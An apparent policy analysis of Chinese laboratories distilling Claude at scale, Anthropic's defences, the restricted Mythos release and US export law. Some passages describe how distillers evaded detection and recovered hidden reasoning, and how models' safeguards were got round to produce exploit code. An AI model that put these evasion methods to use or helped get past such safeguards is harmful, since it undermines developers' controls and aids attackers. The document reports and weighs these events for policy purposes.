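MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges with Claude, nearly four fifths of the total. Anthropic identified MiniMax from metadata and from the computers the traffic came through, then checked the timing against the company's public product plans. It caught the campaign while MiniMax was still training the model that the data was for. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A laboratory that can switch so fast has probably automated the collection,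 so the release of a better model gives it better training data the next day.

The laboratories reached Claude through proxy services that other customers also use. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers.

On 10 June, Anthropic reported larger numbers in a letter to the two senior members of the US Senate Banking Committee about operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory. According to AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026), which carries a Reuters report on the letter, Anthropic counted over 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. In September, Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba-affiliated operators.

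The two Alibaba counts overlap, so they cannot be added. Even if all 28.8 million exchanges fell in May and early June, at least 122 million of the 151 million came after 5 June, when the period covered by the letter ended. Either the operators sped up after Anthropic found them, or Anthropic had at first seen only a small part of what they were doing. Both possibilities suggest weaknesses in the controls, which by then included the ownership rule and the first identity checks.

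The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) lists Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai, and quotes Anthropic on the phone maker Xiaomi. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* adds the AI company SenseTime and gives a second total for Moonshot of more than 23 million exchanges between May and July.

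Anthropic says Moonshot silently passed its customers' requests to Claude and presented the replies as coming from its own Kimi model. This gave customers better answers and gave Moonshot real questions with strong replies to train on. Some of the forwarded conversations contained sensitive information from multinational companies and from people connected to governments. Some resellers do the reverse and sell Qwen as Claude.

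Moonshot's requests were also hard to spot. Over ten days it relayed almost 300,000 of them through 5,380 accounts, or five or six a day per account, which is what an ordinary user might send. ThePrint reports that the Alibaba-linked operation peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account, one every hundred seconds around the clock. A limit on daily use would catch the Alibaba-linked accounts but miss Moonshot's.

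Anthropic also says that laboratories buy transcripts of other people's conversations from resellers. Qian's sources described such a trade in the spring, but nobody had verified it, and Anthropic's statement is still only one party's claim. If it is true, a laboratory can get Claude's outputs without having an account that Anthropic could close.

### Evidence from outside Anthropic

Anthropic competes with every company it has accused. It also wants tighter controls on chip exports, and in February it cited the campaigns to argue for them. It said that Chinese progress that appears to prove the controls have failed depends in significant part on American models' outputs. The June letter reached the senators shortly before a hearing on AI. In February, Anthropic described its evidence but did not publish the records behind it, so readers had to trust its attribution, though it said other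 companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

Alibaba did not respond to Reuters when the June allegation became public, but Chinese state media disputed the allegation. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, the former head of a SenseTime research institute, who called the accusation a "kick away the ladder" tactic and pointed out that distillation is common across the industry. Neither point is relevant to whether people working for Alibaba used the accounts. Tian was also not a neutral expert, and Anthropic named SenseTime itself less than three months later.

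The National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Federal Bureau of Investigation provided stronger support on 8 September. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies did not simply repeat Anthropic's list of seven, which omitted StepFun.

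The advisory is less careful in its details. It lists twelve American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. The list includes GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August or September 2025, months after DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later updates of V3 and R1, or they may have merged lists from different periods. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to download and build on. These errors don't clear the six companies, but they make the advisory unreliable on which outputs were used to train which model.

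The best independent evidence of the practice is in Chinese researchers' own publications. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports the findings of a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents. In one 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a smaller OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. Alibaba researchers reported in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, although OpenAI has never supported users in China.

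AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) describes an earlier Reuters review that found more than 80 papers and patents showing Chinese military researchers training domestic systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Both companies want to exclude these users most.

Such papers confirm that Chinese institutions openly distil American models. They don't confirm the millions of exchanges, since developers are unlikely to publish papers about running thousands of fraudulent accounts. The public still depends for information about the campaigns' size on the American companies and on agencies that probably got much of their information from those companies.

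### How much data the laboratories collected

Anthropic reports the number of exchanges, but the amount of text is what matters for training. If the 16 million exchanges in the February disclosure averaged 2,000 tokens (about 1,500 words), they would total 32 billion tokens. Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, because long coding tasks produce long exchanges, and estimates 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax combined. The table shows the total for each reported campaign at 2,000 and 10,000 tokens per exchange.

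| Campaign | Exchanges | Tokens at 2,000 each | Tokens at 10,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, to February 2026 | 150,000 | 0.3 billion | 1.5 billion |
| Moonshot, to February 2026 | 3.4 million | 7 billion | 34 billion |
| MiniMax, to February 2026 | 13 million | 26 billion | 130 billion |
| Moonshot, May to July 2026 | 23 million | 46 billion | 230 billion |
| Alibaba-linked, May to July 2026 | 151 million | 302 billion | 1.5 trillion |

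The two main stages of training are pre-training, which teaches a model language and general knowledge from a huge body of text, and then fine-tuning, which teaches it to follow instructions, reason and use tools. DeepSeek reported pre-training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so 32 billion tokens would be about 0.2% of that. But Olmo 3's fine-tuning set held only 20 billion tokens, and Lambert thinks ten times as many would have been reasonable. By that standard, MiniMax alone had collected enough for a whole fine-tuning set by February, and the Alibaba-linked operators collected enough for fifteen, even at the lower assumption.

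DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are small by either standard. Lambert expected them to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model and guessed that a small team had run the experiment without most of the company knowing.

These totals probably overstate the useful data. In agentic work, each request usually sends the whole conversation again, so token counts include the same text many times. Some of the traffic may also have been ordinary use, which adds to the totals whether or not anyone trains on the output. The three agencies say that MiniMax used Claude Code to write its own software, and Alibaba's staff evidently used it too, since the company later forbade it.

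The amount of training data is also a poor predictor of its effect. Lambert notes that training on a particular teacher model's outputs sometimes makes the student model worse, for reasons researchers do not fully understand, so results depend on choosing and filtering the data well. A few thousand well-filtered examples could be more useful than billions of poorly filtered tokens.

### What hiding the reasoning changes

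In October 2026 Anthropic reported its first clear success against distillers. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that new methods had cut the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that the safeguards restrict access to Claude's reasoning and quotes Anthropic as saying that distillers now extract "10 to 100 times" fewer reasoning tokens. That is a cut of 90 to 99%, so Anthropic's figure for harvested data seems to cover only reasoning tokens, not everything the distillers collect.

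How much that hurts them depends on what they want to copy. Two studies, one of maths problems and one of web agents, measured the effect on small student models and got very different results. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), a version of Qwen with 1.5 billion parameters solved 74.9% of a set of school maths problems after training on the teacher model's full reasoning, but 6.1% after training on final answers alone. A maths answer is often a single number, and the student learns almost nothing from it.

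*Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) trained a student model to carry out tasks on websites. The student succeeded on 41.5% of tasks when its training data included the teacher's reasoning and on 33.6% when it didn't, a loss of about a fifth. An agent's clicks and commands are visible, so a student can copy much of the skill from them. Anthropic says the laboratories mostly wanted coding, tool use and agentic work, which are closer to the web tasks than to the maths problems. If large models behave like these small ones, hiding 99% of the reasoning would remove much less than 99% of the benefit.

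Showing part of a model's reasoning could hinder distillation more than hiding all of it. When the researchers cut each of the web agent's reasoning passages to 500 characters, the student's success rate fell to 31.0%, and at 250 characters it fell to 26.8%. Both rates were lower than with no reasoning at all, perhaps because the student learned to stop mid-thought. But in the maths study, where the reasoning was rewritten instead of cut, the student solved 13.6% of the problems, far fewer than with the original reasoning but more than with answers alone.

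The three agencies similarly recommend that developers subtly alter their responses to accounts they suspect. The advantage over closing an account is that a distiller who doesn't notice will keep collecting bad data. But an honest customer whom the detector wrongly flags would also get altered answers and have no way of knowing.

Distillers have found ways around hidden reasoning before. DeepSeek, for example, asked Claude to reconstruct the thinking behind a finished answer. OpenAI had also accused DeepSeek of accessing the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models. The October figures are early, and they count only the extraction that Anthropic detects.

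### How much of China's progress it explains

A US official told Reuters that Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disputed this, calling distillation one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The agencies described distillation as the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement".

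The strongest argument on the American side is that distillation saves computing power, which China lacks. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that a laboratory can keep the American model's answer to one expensive query and train on it repeatedly. Lambert agrees that Chinese laboratories use American models as a substitute for chips, and thinks getting access to a banned model is much easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips.

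Lambert doubts that distillation explains the progress, though. The best models now depend on large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts. Most of the computing goes into generating those attempts, and another company's model cannot generate them. Chinese laboratories have published excellent work on the technique. But a stronger model can still supply the tasks and grade the attempts, and Anthropic says the laboratories used Claude for both. So distillation may contribute even at this stage, where Lambert expects it to matter less.

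In one prominent case, timing limits how much distillation could have contributed. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that Moonshot distilled Fable 5 to develop Kimi K3, and the agencies agree. Fable 5 had been out for only a few days when the June order took it offline until the end of the month, and Moonshot announced K3 in July. Moonshot therefore had a few weeks of access at most, which was long enough to improve K3's fine-tuning but too late to affect its pre-training. This is compatible with Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026), which mentions only one distillation case involving a model of the Fable or Mythos class.

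Some of the progress may also be shallower than it looks. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that distillation can bring a model's benchmark scores close to the leader's without copying how the leader recovers from mistakes. In that case, distillation would explain more of the narrowing gap in benchmark scores than in practical performance.

The two sides rarely put a number on their claims. Chris Meserole, head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of American AI companies, testified that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months and that distillation had helped cut that lead to 4 to 6 months. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* also cites the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, which measured a smaller change. In cyber abilities, open-weight models trailed closed ones by 6 to 10 months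 in 2025 and by 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, though neither measurement shows why the gap narrowed.

Suppose, as in Commey's model of delay, that each route to a substitute has its own rate and the rates add up. With Chinese models 5 months behind, distillation would matter as follows:

| Distillation's share of the combined rate | Lag if distillation stopped |
|---|---|
| A quarter ("one factor") | 6.7 months |
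| Half ("the main reason") | 10 months |
| Two thirds (all of Meserole's narrowing) | 15 months |

The labels roughly paraphrase what people said, and Meserole did not attribute the whole change to distillation. But the range shows that a perfect defence could be worth anywhere from less than two extra months to ten.

The best test would be to train the same model with and without the American outputs. Only the Chinese laboratories can do that with their real data, and they have little reason to publish the results. Outsiders could approximate the test by taking a published Chinese model that has not been fine-tuned, training one copy on 30 billion tokens from a stronger model, and training another on an equal amount of data of the kind a Chinese laboratory could make for itself. They could then use the usual rate of progress to convert the difference in scores into months. The web-agent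 study did this on a small scale for one ingredient of the training data.

Anthropic's October safeguards provide a rougher test. If they work, Chinese models should start to fall behind, more so on the skills the laboratories were copying from Claude than on others. No change would suggest that distillation mattered little, but it could also mean that the laboratories had switched to OpenAI's or Google's models or were using data they already had. The test would be much more convincing if all the leading American companies tightened their defences at the same time.

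Chinese officials have not denied that the practice exists. When US Commerce Department officials raised it in Chengdu in July 2026, their Chinese counterparts defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments. Chinese government documents encourage companies to distil models to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but do not tell them to use American ones. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs.

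### Why rivals find it hard to cooperate

A laboratory that is kept out of one American model can use another. If three companies each kept it out 90% of the time, and their defences failed independently, it would still get into at least one of them 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³). Each company's restriction is therefore worth more if its rivals restrict access too, and each would benefit from knowing which accounts the others have caught.

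In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, which they had founded with Microsoft in 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). Amazon and Meta are also members, so the forum includes the three largest American cloud companies (Amazon, Microsoft and Google). This matters because many distillers access the models through cloud services.

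SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, is not a member, although the agencies list Grok among the models that both DeepSeek and Moonshot distilled. No startups or smaller companies are members either, including the aggregators that pass requests to many models and strip out the details that would identify the sender. A laboratory that the members block can still seek access through these companies.

Members also seem to share less than they could. Meserole testified, according to Just Security, that antitrust law had made them cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and that they had not discussed how to counter it. Antitrust law forbids competitors to agree on certain things, such as prices or how much to sell. A company's lawyers may be unsure whether a shared list of suspicious accounts is a security measure or an agreement about whom to serve. The Justice Department and the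 Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidance on cooperation between competitors in late 2024.

Companies probably face little legal risk in exchanging lists of accounts opened with stolen credit cards. They face more if they jointly decide to offer new models only to trusted partners for the first few months, which might delay distillation more than any other measure. Courts could treat such an agreement as a restraint on output, which they may condemn without weighing its benefits. The companies also have other reasons not to cooperate, including rivalry, so antitrust law may be a convenient excuse as well as a real obstacle.

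The Just Security article supports a bill that its writers helped develop. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks and two members of the House introduced it on 23 July 2026. It would protect companies that share information about distillation by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, and would let them coordinate delays in model releases if they told the Justice Department first. A company would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and only to reduce security risks.

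Congress took 20 months to resolve a similar problem with sharing information about cyberattacks. In April 2014 the same two agencies assured companies that they could share it, but private plaintiffs could still sue, and Congress settled the matter with a law in December 2015. If this bill took another 20 months, it would pass in March 2028. At the rate Anthropic recorded between May and July 2026, the Alibaba-linked operators alone would send Claude another billion requests by then.

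## The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic released a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to organisations it had approved. No law required this restriction, which was much broader than a country block because it shut out everyone else regardless of location. Anthropic thought other developers would soon match the model's abilities, so it did not expect to keep them from adversaries for good. It wanted the people who defend software to have them first. The restriction's success therefore depends on how long it delayed adversaries and what defenders did in that time. Events since April allow a rough estimate of the delay, but there is less evidence about what defenders did.

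### A jump in one skill

An attacker has to find a flaw in a piece of software and then write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to do something the software's owner never intended. Anthropic was most worried about exploits. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Mythos Preview could turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and combine those into a complete one, and that this was a main reason for the restricted release. In one experiment, Anthropic had its models attack flaws in the Firefox browser that the next version had already fixed. Mythos Preview wrote 181 working exploits, while Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, wrote two in several hundred attempts.

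In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also reports continued improvement on isolated hacking puzzles and significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps.

In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The review combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, into one index and compares each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Some critics who had argued that the two models were about equal were often looking at an early version of Mythos Preview, or at benchmarks on which both models were already close to the maximum score.

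The evidence was much weaker for finding flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But the organisations were searching much harder, with up to $100 million of free usage from Anthropic, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had already run several AI scanners over their code. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch concludes that the model's practical advantage in finding flaws is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious.

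### The approved customers

The programme for approved customers is called Project Glasswing. Its launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Beyond the free credits, participants paid $25 per million tokens sent to the model and $125 per million tokens it produced.

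On 2 June Anthropic added to Project Glasswing about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic says in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that each had to meet security requirements first, and that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

Leakage is easier to control with a list of 200 approved customers than with a list of blocked countries, because people can't open an account just by using a borrowed phone number and a foreign payment card. The remaining risk is that someone inside an approved organisation, or with a login stolen from it, misuses the model. That risk isn't small, since some partners have tens of thousands of employees.

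OpenAI also vets customers for cybersecurity work, but it began by selling GPT-5.5 to the public and offering a separate version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for security work. In June it made that version more capable and more permissive, and on key benchmarks it beat Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). By August both companies required organisations to register for their strongest hacking models, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes, which makes this an unusual case of a rival restricting access too.

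Anthropic moved towards the same arrangement on 9 June, when it released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that limit its help with risky tasks and kept Mythos 5 for vetted customers. A week earlier, it had said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for such a release. Amazon's researchers soon got Fable 5 to produce exploit code, and the order that followed also covered Mythos 5. When the controls ended, Anthropic restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations with the government's approval, so the government now had some say over a list that Anthropic had drawn up by itself.

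The restriction is still in place but looser. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams and life scientists can apply for access through verification programmes. The price has fallen by about two thirds since April. Anthropic keeps customers' data for 30 days by default to check for misuse.

### Less than five months

In June, Anthropic said it expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, which meant December at the earliest. On 14 August, the Chinese laboratory Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, announced GLM-5.3. About two weeks later it published the weights for anyone to download. Anthropic later said that GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind as Mythos Preview. Counting from 7 April, Mythos Preview's lead over open-weight models had lasted about 20 weeks.

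That was much quicker than the trend implied. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead, other closed models should have caught up with it around November. In the middle of the year, AISI found open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind closed ones on hacking tasks, so an open-weight model should have matched Mythos Preview between March and June 2027. Even with the low end of Epoch's interval and the shortest lag, the expected date was November 2026.

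Distillation may explain part of the speed. Zhipu also trained GLM-5.3 specifically for security tasks by having it practise them in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Alternatively, GLM-5.3 may not actually match Mythos Preview.

### How equal the two models are

The claim of parity comes mostly from Anthropic. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 29 September 2026) reported that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete exploits without human help. The table shows the paper's main result, as given in Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026), beside Zhipu's own published figures, taken from eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

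| Test | Who reported it | GLM-5.3 | Anthropic's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working exploits in 410 attempts | Anthropic | 50 | 56 (Mythos Preview) |
| ExploitBench | Zhipu | 54.4% | 78.0% (Mythos 5) |
| ExploitGym, six-hour limit | Zhipu | 130 tasks | 247 tasks (Mythos 5) |
| CyberGym | Zhipu | 84.5% | 83.8% (Mythos 5) |

If both models had 410 attempts, Anthropic's result is a success rate of 12.2% for GLM-5.3 and 13.7% for Mythos Preview. The gap of 1.5 percentage points has a standard error of about 2.3, so chance could easily produce it. But the data would also fit a true gap of six points, which would leave GLM-5.3 with little more than half of Mythos Preview's success rate. The 410 attempts were probably ten at each of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench. If so, the comparison covers only attacks on the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser.

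Zhipu's figures suggest a wider gap. GLM-5.3 scored well below Mythos 5 on the two tests of exploit writing. Epoch considers the third test, CyberGym, nearly saturated, so a tie there is weak evidence of equal ability. Mythos 5 is newer than Mythos Preview, but Epoch describes it as only modestly better, so that improvement is unlikely to account for the whole difference. ExploitBench gives partial credit for each stage of an attack, so GLM-5.3's score of 54.4% is not the share of flaws it fully exploited.

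Oddly, the company selling the model reports the larger gap. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and gains if customers and lawmakers think open-weight models are dangerous, but its result could still be right.

The American government's assessment does not establish whether GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview. On 17 September, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), ranked GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, a finding that Anthropic and Congress both cite. The ranking compares GLM-5.3 only with other open-weight models, but it does confirm fast progress. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) had put Zhipu's previous model level with Opus 4.6, which managed two Firefox exploits. CAISI then scored Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 32% on ExploitBench, ahead of GLM-5.2. Zhipu's 54.4% would be another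 large step if both scores came from the same test setup.

Complete attacks are harder than single exploits. GLM-5.3 finished three of the security firm Irregular's 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but it was still behind the leading models. On a different set of Irregular's scenarios, Mythos Preview succeeded in 29.2% of all its runs, a stricter measure than finishing a scenario at least once.

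Together, the tests suggest that GLM-5.3 was close to Mythos Preview at turning a known flaw into an exploit and somewhat behind it at carrying out a whole attack. So the five-month figure in the joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on China is about right for exploits and probably too low for whole attacks.

GLM-5.3 is also easier to misuse than Fable 5. Fasano and colleagues got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude. Removing the safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing, according to the House committee. Zhipu did hold back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners used the model, and its announcement echoed Glasswing's language. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had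 publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Anthropic's example seems to have had some influence in Beijing, though only briefly.

### What defenders did with the time

By early June the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic said that the bottleneck had become checking the flaws, telling the people responsible, and fixing them. Many partners also used Mythos Preview to write patches and to check new code before release, but Anthropic's announcement gives no figure for how many of the flaws had been fixed.

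Some partners evidently used the time well. According to Epoch AI, Palo Alto Networks claimed that Mythos Preview and similar models did a year's worth of simulated attacks on its systems in under three weeks. Open-source software was further behind. Two months into the programme, Anthropic was still discussing with other organisations how to review and patch open-source code on a much larger scale. Fixes also protect only those who install them. The programmer jyn, who wrote in September that Glasswing was running out of time, thinks the hard part that remains is deploying the fixes.

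The case for a short delay is that software repairs last. If a maintainer fixes a flaw in May and users install the update, a model that arrives in August cannot exploit it, however good it is. A five-month head start can therefore do permanent good, while keeping a product from an adversary for five months rarely does. The partners were also well chosen, because a fix in Apple's or Microsoft's software reaches hundreds of millions of people outside Glasswing.

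Critics can reply that the head start went to very few organisations. The early partners had about 20 weeks before GLM-5.3's weights came out, and the organisations added in June had at most 12 weeks. Everyone else had no head start, apart from any security teams that Anthropic or OpenAI had vetted separately. Fable 5 was on sale to ordinary customers from June, but its safeguards limited the help a defender would want. If a small software company wanted a model to attack its own product to check whether a flaw was real, it got a capable, unrestricted one on the same day as criminals did. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need such tools, and 200 organisations would be at most 0.1% of that number.

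Selection could also give some security firms a commercial advantage, since those with Mythos Preview could offer customers something that unapproved competitors could not. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, published by IAPS, a think tank that wants governments to treat the model as an urgent security risk, describes Glasswing as limiting Mythos to "a few major technology companies". That was true in April but less so after the June expansion.

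Anthropic and its critics both have a point, but the bottleneck in patching weakens both cases. If maintainers could not keep up with the reports from 50 partners, giving the model to 50,000 organisations in April would mostly have lengthened the queue of reports, and attackers would have had the model too. More money for repairs in the first weeks would probably have done more good than more partners. Anthropic set aside $4 million for open-source security organisations, compared with $100 million in credits for using the model, and said in June that it would shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them.

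The head start matters only if attackers use the models once they have them, and so far there are few signs of that. Blanco reports that, in the judgement of the distillation sceptic Nathan Lambert, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after its release. This is only weakly reassuring, because a model that runs on the attacker's own computers leaves no record with its developer, and investigators can take months to work out how a break-in happened.

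Attackers may also not need a model as strong as Mythos Preview. In late September and early October, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to the public reports that the House committee cites, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Saxe had already argued in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that the debate should move beyond denying attackers the best models. The break-ins support that view, since no restriction on Mythos Preview could have prevented them, though faster repairs at the banks might have.

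## US laws and bills on foreign access to AI models

US law has never included a general requirement that AI companies block Chinese customers from hosted models. It bars companies from serving some customers, mostly under sanctions that predate these models, and lets companies decide whether to serve the rest. Since April 2026, the White House and Congress have been working on ways to punish Chinese developers for distillation. Their proposals borrow a good deal from the companies' own rules, so they are a useful test of whether voluntary access restrictions can become binding law.

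### What the law requires

The Treasury Department administers the strictest rules. It forbids Americans to do most business with anyone in Iran, North Korea or Cuba. It also forbids them to deal with anyone on its list of blocked persons, or with any company that blocked persons together own at least half of. Russia faces narrower restrictions. Since September 2024, American companies have been barred from supplying customers there with cloud services for business-management or design software, among other things. China is under no comparable embargo.

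The Entity List restricts exports, and the Commerce Department has traditionally not counted remote use of cloud software as an export. A Chinese company on the list therefore needed a licence to buy an American program but not to query a model hosted in the United States. A separate Commerce rule forbids Americans to knowingly support weapons programmes or military-intelligence agencies in China and several other countries, and it can cover services as well as goods.

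| Would-be customer | Must an American company refuse hosted access? |
|---|---|
| A person in Iran or North Korea | Yes, with narrow exceptions |
| A company under Treasury blocking sanctions, or at least half owned by such companies | Yes |
| Chinese military intelligence | Yes, if the company knows who the customer is |
| A Chinese company on the Entity List | Generally not, on Commerce's traditional view |
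| Any other Chinese company, or its subsidiary in Singapore | No |

In January 2025 the Biden administration's Commerce Department issued a rule, as part of a larger package on chips, that required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Few if any models had then reached that threshold. The rule exempted open-weight models. It also did not cover hosted access, because a customer who sends a model a question never receives the weights. The Trump administration withdrew the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies would have had to comply. Even if it had stayed in place, it would not have stopped any of the distillation campaigns that Anthropic later reported, because it did not cover hosted access.

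Congress has concentrated on chips. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department require licences when foreigners use controlled chips over the internet. The bill had not become law by spring 2026, and the department's November 2026 rule on data centres partly overlaps with it. Restricting chip use in this way makes it harder for a Chinese laboratory to train on distilled data, but does not stop it from collecting the data.

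The June 2026 order to Anthropic is the only time the Commerce Department has treated access to a hosted model as something it could license. Since the department lifted the order, American companies can again sell hosted access to most Chinese firms, but they can't be sure the department won't issue another.

### The White House memorandum

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, signed a memorandum known as NSTM-4 about foreign campaigns, mostly from China, to distil American models. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), the memorandum commits the government to warn American AI companies about distillers and their methods, help the companies coordinate, and work with them to develop best practices. It commits the government only to "explore a range of measures" to punish distillers. The next day the State Department reportedly told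 American diplomats to raise the matter with other governments, and sent a formal message to Beijing.

The memorandum places no duty on AI companies. *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), from the think tank IAPS, criticizes it for not addressing chips. Distillers need chips to train a model on the answers they collect, whether they buy the chips or rent them in a third country. IAPS also wanted the White House to specify which laws it would use against distillers and how it would enforce them.

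The November chip rule covers some of the renting, but penalties have been slow. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions on 21 July (Fedasiuk, *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, 2026), but by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List for distillation (Zhou, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, 2026).

Adding a company to the Entity List might not deter much distillation. Zhipu had been on the list since January 2025 for other reasons, yet it released GLM-5.3 nineteen months later, and Anthropic counted it among the seven laboratories distilling Claude. The listing probably made chips harder for Zhipu to get, but it evidently did not stop the company from using American models.

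### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

The main proposal in Congress is H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, which Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced on 15 April. It would give the government 180 days to identify which foreign entities have carried out "model extraction attacks", roughly meaning distillation without permission, and which have sold the accounts that made them possible. Congress would get a report 30 days later, and by then a committee of agencies would vote on whether to add the entities and their affiliates to the Entity List. A public website would name the attackers for up to five years. The president could also choose to freeze the entities' American assets and forbid Americans to deal with them.

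The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April, by 43 votes to 0 according to IAPS, but it still needed the full House, the Senate and the president's signature. The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration’s Actions to Stop China’s AI Theft* (2026) describes this committee vote as the bill's "passage". FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, endorsed the bill in June, and on 15 November Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) still urged the federal government to pass it. Its best chance may be the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress usually finishes in December. Just Security wrote in the spring that the Foreign Affairs Committee's export-control bills might be added to it.

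Descriptions also differ on which department would run the process. Under the introduced text, the State Department would make the first assessment and keep the public list, while Commerce would report to Congress, carry out the later assessments and collect information from companies. According to IAPS, the committee adopted an amendment in April that gave State's tasks to Commerce, but at the end of June FDD Action still described State as making the assessment.

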